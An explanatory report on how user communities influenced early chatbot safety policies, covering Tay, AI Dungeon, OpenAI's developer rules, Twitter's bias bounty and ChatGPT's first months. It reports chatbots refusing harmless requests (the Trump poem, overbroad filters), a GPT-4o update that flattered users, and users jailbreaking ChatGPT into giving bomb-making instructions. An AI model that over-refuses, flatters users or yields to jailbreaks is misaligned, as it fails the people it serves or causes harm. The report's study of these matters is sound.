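# How public user communities influenced early chatbot safety policies

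## Who writes a chatbot's rules and how users' complaints reach them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, write their replies with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company that runs a chatbot decides what it may do and how people may use it. A safety policy is any such rule or control, whether the company writes it into its terms, trains it into the model or builds it into the product.

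From ChatGPT's first days, people posted its failures on Twitter and Reddit, swapped ways around its restrictions, and argued over whether those restrictions were too loose or too tight. These user communities include anyone who discusses a chatbot on forums the company hosts or in public or semi-public places it does not direct, such as subreddits, Discord servers, and prompt-sharing sites. Companies have often changed a rule soon after a burst of complaints, and have sometimes credited users for the change. It is harder to establish that users caused a change, because journalists and regulators may have wanted it too, and the company may have planned it anyway.

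### Where a rule can sit

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can't see where the refusal came from. The rule behind it may be in any of six places. A company can change some of these within hours, but others take months, which limits what a public complaint can achieve in a given week.

The usage policy is the published document on what customers may do with the service. It binds people, and the company can enforce it by closing accounts. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), anyone who breaks or gets around the rules may lose access. Staff could rewrite such a page in an afternoon, though customers may get notice. The 2025 version was online by 3 October and took effect on 29 October. The latest revision took effect on 20 November 2026. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI says it revises the policy to keep the rules from being overly restrictive and to strengthen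 protections for users. Changing the policy's wording does not by itself change the chatbot's answers.

A chatbot's answers depend partly on people who rate sample replies under written guidelines. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), staff met the raters weekly to settle questions, and the model generalised from the ratings to requests nobody had foreseen. A company can therefore change a guideline from one week to the next, but users see no difference until a newly trained model comes out. The same delay affects the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI has since 2024 set out how its models should behave. Any employee can propose a change to it, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The writers usually aim zero to three months ahead of what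 the models currently do, so a change to the text may take months to show up in conversations.

The guidelines take effect during fine-tuning, a stage of training. In one common form, the company scores the model's replies on several measures at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model towards replies that score higher. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after putting it into ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. Reversing an update is much faster. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, which had made the model flatter its users, it took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. Users are therefore far more likely to get a quick answer when they ask the company to undo a change than when they ask for an improvement, even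 if both requests concern the same trained behaviour.

A company can act even faster by changing the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before the user's first message and normally hides from the user. OpenAI rewrote its system prompt late on the Sunday night before that withdrawal began. Willison, a programmer who compared the two versions on his blog, found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, staff changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok on a Monday in July 2025, and by the next day *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was reporting users' complaints about Grok's politics. Changing the prompt has limits, though. According to The Decoder, a news site on AI, the New York Times found that xAI's updates had moved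 Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, but that Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

A moderation filter is a separate program that flags messages or replies that break a policy, so that the company can block them. Developers train the traditional kind on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. It has no access to the policy itself, so they have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer kind that reads the policy text each time it checks something, so staff can revise the policy faster than they could retrain a filter. This checking takes more computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. According to the same document, OpenAI often launches a model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. If a filter loosens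 a month after launch, the company may have planned to loosen it regardless of what users posted.

Product limits, finally, are restrictions in the software around the model, such as a cap on the number of messages in a conversation, an age check, or the removal of a feature. They don't require training, so engineers can impose or lift them within hours. xAI used the most drastic limit in July 2025, when it temporarily disabled Grok on X after faulty instructions had been reaching the chatbot for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts. Product limits are usually imprecise. A cap on conversation length, for example, ends long harmless conversations along with the bad ones, so it tends to produce new complaints.

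### Routes from the user to the company

The simplest way for users to complain to a company is a public post, which is free and needs no reply. It works only if someone at the company reads it, and early on some people there did. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were deliberately making language models misbehave in the winter of 2022–23. It reports that a few prolific users' Twitter accounts and collections became reference works for model developers, who urgently needed help finding gaps.

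Many posts reach a wider audience through the press. Research on social media companies suggests that press coverage matters, though no comparable record exists for chatbots. Marchal, Hoes and colleagues (2025), in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, matched news coverage from 2005 to 2021 against an archive of policy documents from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and found that sustained negative coverage predicted changes to the rules. They counted changes but did not examine whether the new rules addressed the criticism. Habib and Nithyanand (2021), in *Reddit and the Fourth Estate*, studied 120 communities that Reddit banned or restricted for toxic content between 2015 and 2020. These communities had scored nearly three times as high on a measure of bad press as equally toxic communities that Reddit left alone. Only 43 of the 120 had received any press attention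 beforehand, so bad press can't be the whole explanation.

A post on a company's own forum may reach only other customers, even though the forum looks like a more direct line to the company. In *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone asks how the company uses ratings. Another poster replies that the thumbs do not directly train the model, and adds, "We have no idea how they review, prioritize or use these little thumbs". The reply may have been correct at the time, but by April 2025 OpenAI was using thumbs as a training signal.

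Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a type of structured feedback, the ratings and reports that a company collects in a fixed form. To report a dangerous reply in ChatGPT, a user taps thumbs down and selects "Safety or Legal concern" as the issue. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, shared links and forum posts. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about their use of such features. Three quarters had given a thumbs up or down, and 29% had written a comment. Of the 152 who had commented, about 17 had received any response. Commenters mostly wanted to improve performance or report a fault, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design, in which each person rates a single reply alone, cannot revise the rating later and never learns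 whether others have had the same problem.

People on a subreddit can compare cases and notice patterns, which the thumbs button doesn't let them do. But subreddits represent only a minority of users. Only about one in five people in that survey had shared feedback anywhere outside ChatGPT, most often on Twitter. The share among all users is probably lower, because the survey recruited partly on forums and a Discord server for ChatGPT enthusiasts.

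The company sets the terms of two further routes. One is a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope. Such programmes usually ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before making it public. In return, many offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within the stated rules. But if a bounty covers only security holes, it pays nothing for a report that a chatbot refuses to discuss breast cancer.

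The other route is testing by people the company employs or invites. OpenAI has internal experts try each new model by hand, and for its most advanced models it adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the system fail to find its weaknesses. It also gives a candidate model to a small share of ordinary users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. In May 2025 OpenAI said it would sometimes add a phase for volunteers who want to comment before launch. These testers can stop a release, whereas people posting on Reddit can usually only get a model fixed after its release. But the company chooses the testers, and they look mainly for problems it has already thought of.

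### Revealing, spreading and pressing

User communities expose failures in a chatbot's rules, for example by posting screenshots of biased or dangerous replies. They also share ways around the rules, mainly jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce what its rules forbid. Finally, they press for changes through petitions, cancelled subscriptions or persistent complaints.

One post can do more than one of these. A working jailbreak shows the company where its training is weak, but it also reveals the method to everyone who reads the thread. People's motives don't clearly separate helping the company from spreading the method either. Inie and colleagues' interviewees included doctoral students, software engineers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm, and some worked at Microsoft or Google. They were motivated mostly by curiosity or fun, with some concern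 about harm.

Whether a company's response counts as a success for users depends on what they wanted. Someone who reveals a failure generally wants it fixed, but someone who spreads a jailbreak generally wants it to keep working, so a company that closes the gap has reacted to the community by doing the opposite of what it wanted. Users may also press for stricter rules, for example after a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, or for looser ones, very often because the chatbot refuses harmless requests. A company that hears both demands can truthfully say that it listened to users even if it satisfies only one group.

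### Four questions about influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have long struggled with the same problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews three ways of measuring influence: tracing the steps from a demand to a decision, asking those involved who had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Each is biased, and Dür recommends combining them. Researchers can combine them for chatbots by asking four questions.

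1. Did the company name users as the reason? This is the easiest evidence to find and among the easiest to fake. Dür notes that lobbyists and decision-makers both have motives to misstate who influenced whom. A specific credit is worth more than a general one: OpenAI has said that public feedback led to many changes in the Model Spec, which tells us little about any particular change.

2. Did the change follow closely? What counts as close depends on where the rule sits. Two days is plausible for a system prompt and almost impossible for a newly trained model.

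3. Does the change match what users asked for? This can catch influence that left no paper trail, but it also counts coincidences. The Grok instructions of July 2025 told the model to treat subjective views from the media as biased. Some users objected to the resulting answers, while Musk had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The new text fits his complaint much better than theirs, though Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether he was behind it.

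4. Could a regulator, a lawsuit, a journalist or an internal plan explain the change as well? Journalists are the awkward case. A reporter who writes up users' screenshots is carrying their complaint. One who finds the fault independently is a rival cause.

A "no" on these questions is weaker evidence than a "yes". Dür points out that officials may give a powerful lobby what it wants in advance to avoid a fight, which leaves no campaign to observe. Similarly, if a chatbot company dropped an unpopular restriction before launch because it remembered the last uproar, there would be no user campaign to observe.

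In an invented case, a company updates its chatbot, Tarn, on 1 March, and Tarn then refuses every question about medicine doses. The company announces that it is starting with a strict rule and will review it within a month. Users fill a subreddit with screenshots of Tarn refusing to repeat the dose printed on a packet of paracetamol, and demand the old behaviour back in full. A newspaper runs the screenshots on 4 March. On 6 March the company edits the system prompt so that Tarn gives doses printed on the label but still refuses all others, and it thanks users for their examples in the release note.

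The company specifically credited users, and five days is a short enough gap for a system prompt change to have been a response to them. The match is partial, since users wanted everything back and got only the label doses. The newspaper story is not a real alternative explanation, because it consisted of the users' own screenshots. The announcement of 1 March is a stronger alternative, because it means some loosening was probably coming by April. The evidence suggests that users brought the change forward and probably shaped its detail, though the direction may well have been the company's own. If the company had instead released a newly trained Tarn on 6 March, the same thanks in the release note would be much less credible, because the training would almost certainly have begun before anyone complained.

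## Before ChatGPT: Tay, AI Dungeon and the GPT-3 developers, 2016 to early 2023

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot designed to sound like a good-natured young American woman. Within hours it was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within a day, and a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. By 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised, Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

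Users clearly caused Microsoft to withdraw Tay. The company said so and acted within a day, and there is no other plausible cause. But the people who provoked Tay had not asked Microsoft for anything, and the company removed the product rather than changing a rule. It could do this because Tay was an experiment with no paying customers. Five years later, the start-up Latitude faced a worse problem with AI Dungeon, a game that was its main business.

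### AI Dungeon

In Latitude's game AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on a model that OpenAI had released openly. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

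Within days of the launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on the game's subreddit that several players had sent him examples that had made them deeply uncomfortable. In the following months, others posted that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. For over a year, Latitude did little more than add an optional "safe mode", which screened the model's text for certain words, and ban players when it learned that they had generated sexual content about children.

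Pressure from OpenAI changed that, though the two companies disagree about how it began. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system found such stories in April 2021 and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* says that in early 2021 the company itself noticed players publishing these stories and raised the matter with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. Latitude says it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked ordinary fantasy violence, or quickly build its own. It feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

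Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players, and explained it in a blog post the next day, according to Utah Business. The filter raised many false alarms. Players got warnings for mentioning an eight-year-old laptop, and one told Vice that the game would not let a mother hug her children goodbye before work (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*). Other players posted screenshots of passages the filter should have caught but missed.

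The loss of privacy caused at least as much anger. Latitude said that staff would review flagged stories, including private ones, and might read a player's other stories if a flag looked correct. Many people used the game to write erotica, and one told Vice that they used it to cope with having been sexually abused as a child. That same week, a player revealed a security flaw that had left every story open to outsiders. He had sampled 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31% of them.

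The players Vice interviewed accepted that Latitude had to moderate the game but objected to how it did so. At least one player on Discord feared that the list of forbidden subjects would keep growing. Players cancelled subscriptions and gave the game low ratings in app stores, and its Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. More than 6,000 people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a rival that had not yet released anything but planned to use an open model outside OpenAI's control.

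Some of them also examined the text that Latitude had used to fine-tune the game's model and found unsafe material that Latitude had missed. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then learned that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe text. The game had therefore been producing forbidden scenes by itself, and Latitude had banned some players for text they had not written.

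Latitude said very little in public for weeks, possibly in part because OpenAI had to approve its statements at the time. Latitude later disclosed this requirement in *Taskup Data Incident*, a page about a leak in late May, when about 100 extracts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. A contractor labelling text for OpenAI's own effort to detect sexual content involving children had posted them. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge. Players had feared that strangers would read their private writing, and within about a month strangers had done so, though through a company other than Latitude.

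In August 2021 Latitude stopped its staff from reading private stories. It also reached an agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, that the game would send requests caught by OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. Players could then continue, though more slowly. Under Latitude's later rules, described in its *How does content moderation work?*, nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories, and nothing a player writes in them can lead to a ban. A filter still stops the model from generating content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children.

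Latitude credits players specifically with ending the staff reviews, and the change was exactly what they had asked for. The timing is weaker evidence of their influence, because Latitude could have stopped the reviews in an afternoon but took more than three months, and by then it had also had to deal with the leak. The loss of subscribers is better counted as part of the players' influence, since leaving was the strongest pressure they could apply. OpenAI's consent mattered more as a separate cause, because Latitude could promise fewer false alarms only after OpenAI, its supplier, had agreed to the new arrangement. The players probably changed how Latitude enforced the ban, but they had little effect on the ban itself, which few of them seem to have opposed.

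Players had warned of the same problem in the game's first months, but Latitude responded only with an optional setting and some bans. When OpenAI raised it, Latitude had a filter running within weeks.

### OpenAI's rules for developers

Other businesses that built on GPT-3 also needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI sold access to the model through an API, which let developers' software send text to the model and receive its reply. When the API opened in 2020, OpenAI limited it to approved customers and reviewed every application before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how the developer planned to prevent misuse. They focused particularly on whether users could generate large amounts of text on any subject, which OpenAI considered especially easy to abuse.

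Developers had to describe their safeguards on OpenAI's review form and supply a short video showing, among other things, how the application handled an irrelevant or inappropriate request. OpenAI said it would typically reply within two business days. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer recalled long delays.

OpenAI loosened these controls in steps. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list for the API but kept the review (OpenAI, 2021). It also prohibited adult content, saying its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies records the later changes. From 25 October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for approval, provided they followed the rules. From 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. On 15 February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate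 policies on use cases and content.

On 1 March 2023 OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, it said that it had spent six months collecting feedback from API customers and had made "concrete changes" as a result:

- It had removed the pre-launch review.
- It would no longer use data sent through the API to train models or improve its services, unless the customer opted in.
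- It would keep API data for 30 days by default, with stricter options for some customers.
- It had simplified its terms and usage policies, which now stated that users own what they put in and what they get out.

The dates weaken the case that feedback ended the review. OpenAI had dropped the review almost four months earlier, about ten weeks into the six months of collecting feedback. Complaints could have had an effect in ten weeks, since nobody had to retrain a model, but OpenAI also had its own reasons. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had been approving the overwhelming majority of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly (*Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*). In its November 2022 notice, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI cited better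 prevention of misuse and less friction for developers.

Not every developer wanted OpenAI to drop the old app review, which had been slow but let developers know before launch whether their apps were allowed. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer worried about spending months on an application and learning only after release that it broke a rule. Another wanted OpenAI to offer approval in principle before launch.

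The evidence that feedback mattered is better for the data rules, which did change on 1 March. Gizmodo (2023) reported that OpenAI might have used data from before that date to improve its services unless the customer had opted out. According to TechCrunch, developers had long complained that this was a privacy risk and let OpenAI profit from their data. The new default directly addressed those complaints. Still, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attributed the rewritten terms to both customer feedback and the emerging legal challenges to generative AI. He also said that users had always owned their inputs and outputs, so that part of the announcement clarified an existing rule rather than changing it.

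OpenAI had strong commercial motives for all of this. TechCrunch notes that OpenAI was under growing pressure to make a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and that automated monitoring would let it accept more applications than its staff could vet. The new model cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models, and its first customers included Snap and Instacart. Such companies would probably have been reluctant to send their customers' messages to a supplier that trained on those messages by default.

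Developers could still have influenced OpenAI even if its motive was commercial, because they were paying customers and it wanted their business. The new default on training covered only data sent through the API, not the conversations of people using ChatGPT itself, most of whom paid nothing. OpenAI also did not say whether the feedback came from its public forum or from private conversations with large customers. The announcement is therefore fairly good evidence that customers influenced the data rules, but poor evidence that a user community did.

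### Paying people to report harm

The AI Dungeon players who searched Latitude's training data for unsafe text were unpaid. Twitter's users had also done a good deal of similar work without pay before the company tried paying outsiders for it in the summer of 2021.

The case began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's automatic image cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Over the weekend other users ran their own tests and posted the results, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) recounts. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team investigated for four months and found that the algorithm tended to favour white people over Black people, and women over men. In May 2021 Twitter published the study and began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped on phones.

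Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) traces the change to users' complaints. The change took eight months, and Twitter spent much of that time checking the complaints, which proved correct. Although the algorithm was not a chatbot, the case is stronger evidence of user influence than OpenAI's announcement, because the users' tests were public and Twitter said they prompted its inquiry.

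The bounty then ran from 30 July to 6 August. Twitter (2021) shared the code again and invited anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to look for harms that its own study had missed. The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500, and Tech Brew (2021) put the total at $7,000. About 30 entries arrived, most in the last few hours. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the algorithm preferred young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs and was more likely to show English text than Arabic.

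Choosing winners was harder than in a security bounty, because people disagree about what is harmful and how harmful it is, while a hacker either breaks into a system or doesn't. Twitter's team therefore wrote a scoring guide, which gave extra points for problems affecting more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected in Tech Brew that this discouraged work on harms to small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

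The contest could change little at Twitter because the company had already partly withdrawn the algorithm. It was also a one-off, and Twitter warned that it would reject as "Not Applicable" any bias report sent to its permanent security bounty. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, hoped to make the contest a standing programme but acknowledged that this would take a lot of investment.

*Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a January 2022 report by Kenway, François, Costanza-Chock and two colleagues, examined the idea more broadly. It drew on interviews with people who ran security bounties, and found that a few companies had already extended bounties beyond security but that no clear best practice had emerged. Google and Facebook, for example, had set up programmes for reporting data abuse, and Rockstar Games had one for reporting mistakes in the software that flags cheating players.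 OpenAI cited the report later that year when it held a feedback contest for ChatGPT.

The report warns that bounties do little good unless companies have the staff and procedures to assess submissions and act on them. Bounties can also keep problems hidden, because the company usually has the right to stop a finder from publishing. The platforms that run bounties tend to favour the companies on this point, which Kenway and colleagues attribute to how the platforms make their money. The report recommends fair pay, recruitment from outside computer science, and more protection for researchers who investigate a company's systems without being invited.

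## ChatGPT's first months: public screenshots and OpenAI's first response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", largely so that the public could help find its faults. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people behind it. They recalled that everyone at the company and some outside groups had tried to break the model before the launch. The tests found only the kinds of unwanted replies that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, already produced, so the team considered the risk acceptable.

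### Thumbs, a form and a contest

In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it hoped to hear about issues it was "not already aware of". It already knew that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or give biased answers, and that the moderation filter would miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text. It also knew that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Users could rate a reply with a thumb up or down, or describe a problem on a feedback form linked from the chat window.

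People could also use the form to enter a contest, which OpenAI based partly on ideas in Kenway and colleagues' report on bounties. OpenAI would give up to twenty people $500 each in API credits for feedback sent by 31 December, according to the official rules, *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*. Three OpenAI employees would judge the entries in January. A third of the score was for helping OpenAI understand harms that could occur in real-world, "non-adversarial" conditions, when nobody is trying to trick the chatbot. Another third was for novelty, and the rest was for ideas on collecting feedback from a wider range of people. Ties would go to the entry with the higher score for non-adversarial harms.

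The prizes totaled up to $10,000 in credits, more than Twitter had offered in 2021, but winners could spend them only with OpenAI. The rules did not bar entrants from posting their findings publicly, so the contest avoided one danger that Kenway and colleagues had seen in bounties. Twitter had announced its winners and their findings, but OpenAI promised only to send the winners' names to people who emailed for them within 60 days of the contest's close. It reserved the right to post winning entries on its website but does not appear to have published the winners or any account of the entries, so people outside the company cannot tell whether any entry changed ChatGPT.

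### The first screenshots

More than a million people signed up in the first week, and many of them complained on Twitter. Steven Piantadosi, who heads the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a thread of racist and sexist replies. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) describes one in which only white or Asian men would make good scientists. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022) describes another in which a child's life should not be saved if the child was an African American boy. Another user got song lyrics in which a woman in a lab coat was probably just there to clean the floor. ChatGPT refused openly racist requests, but Piantadosi found its safeguards easy to get around.

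According to The Story Exchange, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw the thread and advised Piantadosi to give the reply a thumbs down. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that the company was leaving users to fix the problem, which he thought called for a serious look at the model's design, training data and goals. Rating a single reply also would not have shown the pattern in the thread, where several biased replies appeared together and were hard to dismiss as flukes.

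Alba reported within days that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, which now replied that it was not appropriate to judge a scientist by race or gender. OpenAI probably did not have time to retrain the model, but it could have adjusted a filter or the system prompt. The answer could also have changed by chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, as Piantadosi said.

Other early screenshots showed jailbreaks, which communities would later collect and trade. *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues* (Lam, 2023) reviewed reports sent to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. Many users had easily got past the filters, some to expose risks or hidden biases. In the more alarming cases, ChatGPT gave instructions for murder or bomb-making.

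OpenAI particularly wanted to know what could go wrong for people using ChatGPT in good faith, but many of the screenshots came from people trying to make it misbehave. Altman complained in December that users were coaxing racist and sexist replies out of the system and then taking offence, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (Prakash, 2023). Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, replied that training AI to be "woke" was a deadly danger. So by mid-December Altman was already hearing both from people who thought ChatGPT's restrictions were too weak and from people who objected to having them.

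OpenAI's staff used the screenshots to identify problems with ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that in the weeks after launch the team went through the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said some examples had gone viral on Twitter, while others came from people who contacted the company quietly. Staff added the jailbreaks they found to the data for training and testing future models.

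Such a specific account is good evidence that public posts affected ChatGPT's training, but weaker evidence that users told OpenAI anything new. Agarwal said that the jailbreaks had not surprised the team much, and that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known problems urgent.

After two weeks of screenshots in which ChatGPT said things it shouldn't, OpenAI's first announced update to the model made it answer more questions. On 15 December OpenAI told users that ChatGPT was now "less likely to refuse to answer questions", according to a copy of the release notes that someone posted on a discussion site as *ChatGPT Dec 15 update*. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) considered it likely that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on feedback from the first weeks. But OpenAI had listed excessive caution among the model's known problems on launch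 day, so it may have begun the work before anyone complained. OpenAI did not credit users with this change in the notes. In its notes of 9 January, it did credit their feedback for a button that stops a reply partway through, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* records.

OpenAI also began testing a daily message limit in December, and users who reached it could get more messages by giving feedback. This presumably brought in more ratings, but people who rate replies just to keep chatting have little reason to rate them carefully.

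### The poem about Trump

Complaints that ChatGPT leaned left began in the press before spreading widely among users. By 20 December 2022, the British online magazine UnHerd (2022) was already describing press attention to the subject and discussing results from the researcher David Rozado. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) traces the wider row to an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Conservatives then began questioning ChatGPT and posting its answers on social media. They condemned, for example, its refusal to use a racial slur even to prevent a hypothetical nuclear apocalypse.

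The best-known example was a tweet on 1 February 2023 that showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and then agreeing to write one about Joe Biden. The tweet reached 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* (2023), and Musk, who by then ran Twitter, called it "a serious concern". A user on OpenAI's forum repeated the test in a thread titled *Is ChatGPT ‘woke’?* and got the same answer. Also on 1 February, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust its systems to their preferences "within broad bounds".

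Semafor distinguished the accusation that OpenAI's employees had deliberately made ChatGPT avoid certain subjects from the accusation that its answers favoured liberal causes. People at OpenAI disputed the first. They told Semafor that the company had never created a rule or any training to avoid Trump, and that they couldn't work out why the model refused. Semafor suggested that the refusal was an accident. Raters may have marked down inflammatory replies in general, and the model may have come to associate Trump with inflammatory text because so much of the writing about him online is hostile. OpenAI's researchers had already noticed ChatGPT refusing other harmless requests.

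The second accusation had stronger support. In mid-April 2023, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave ChatGPT pairs of opposite political statements and asked whether the facts supported each one. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT supported abortion rights, single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on people with high incomes, and rejected the opposite statements. On a few subjects, such as universal basic income, it rejected both statements, so someone who tried only one could have misjudged its politics. Many of the screenshots on Twitter had this weakness, but the Trump tweet was better evidence than most because it compared the same request for two politicians.

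### The post of 16 February

Two weeks after the tweet, OpenAI published its post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* In the opening paragraph, OpenAI acknowledged that users had shared outputs they considered "politically biased, offensive, or otherwise objectionable". It agreed that in many cases their concerns were valid and had uncovered real limitations, but gave no examples. It conceded that ChatGPT sometimes wrongly refused requests and sometimes answered ones it should have refused. It described any political bias that emerged from training as a bug.

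OpenAI released part of its guidelines for raters along with the post. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the advice on "culture war" topics. When a user asked about a controversial subject, ChatGPT was to describe the views of various people and movements without siding with a party or judging one group as good or bad. It should generally write an argument in favour of something if asked, unless the request was inflammatory or dangerous, meaning that it promoted ideas or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. Even then, it could describe historical figures' arguments. The guidelines also prohibited content such as hate speech, incitement to self-harm and attempts to influence the political process.

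One of the examples in the guidelines closely resembles a public complaint. A user had asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and OpenAI told raters that ChatGPT should provide it "without qualifiers". According to The Verge, right-wing news outlets had criticised ChatGPT for refusing to make this argument. The guidelines are dated July 2022, but *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that OpenAI updated them in December to reflect what it had learned from the launch. If OpenAI added the example then, it is the closest thing in these months to a written rule that came from a user's complaint. The example may be older, though, since people could have made the same request of OpenAI's earlier models.

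In either case, the rule was apparently in place before the row over the Trump poem. The immediate change on 16 February was that OpenAI let outsiders read some of the rules. Publishing them was a reasonable answer to the first accusation, because OpenAI had explicitly told raters not to favour any political group. It did little to address the second, because a model can give slanted answers even if its raters have neutral instructions.

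ChatGPT also kept refusing to write the Trump poem after the post. Brookings could still reproduce the refusal in mid-April, but found in early May that ChatGPT would write the poem. One would expect a delay of about three months if the fix had to wait for a newly trained model. But two checks aren't enough to date the change precisely, because ChatGPT may answer the same request differently each time.

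### What became of the promises

The most concrete promise in the post was an upgrade that would let users easily customise ChatGPT, even to produce outputs that OpenAI itself might strongly disagree with. Five months later, OpenAI kept this promise at least in part by launching custom instructions, which let users state preferences for ChatGPT to consider in every future conversation. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) presented the feature as an answer to a different complaint, the nuisance of starting each conversation afresh. How far users' preferences should extend to contested subjects remained unresolved. Two years after the original post, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) restated the company's commitment to customisation, now alongside "intellectual freedom".

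Public input took longer. OpenAI had written that many decisions about ChatGPT's defaults and firm limits "should be made collectively", and that it was in the early stages of piloting ways to consult the public. The clearest result came in August 2025 with OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some of the text where the two differed. The survey gave the public a say, but OpenAI still decided which differences to act on, so the decisions were far from collective.

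Two of OpenAI's promises concerned its raters. The company said it would give them clearer instructions about bias and about controversial figures and themes. Outsiders could not easily check this until May 2024, when OpenAI published the first Model Spec, intended as guidance for its researchers and trainers. OpenAI also said it was working to share demographic information about its raters as a group, because their backgrounds might bias the model. It is unclear whether it did. In the spring of 2023, Brookings was still urging chatbot companies to be open about how they choose raters. OpenAI said it was exploring partnerships for outside audits but did not commit to any.

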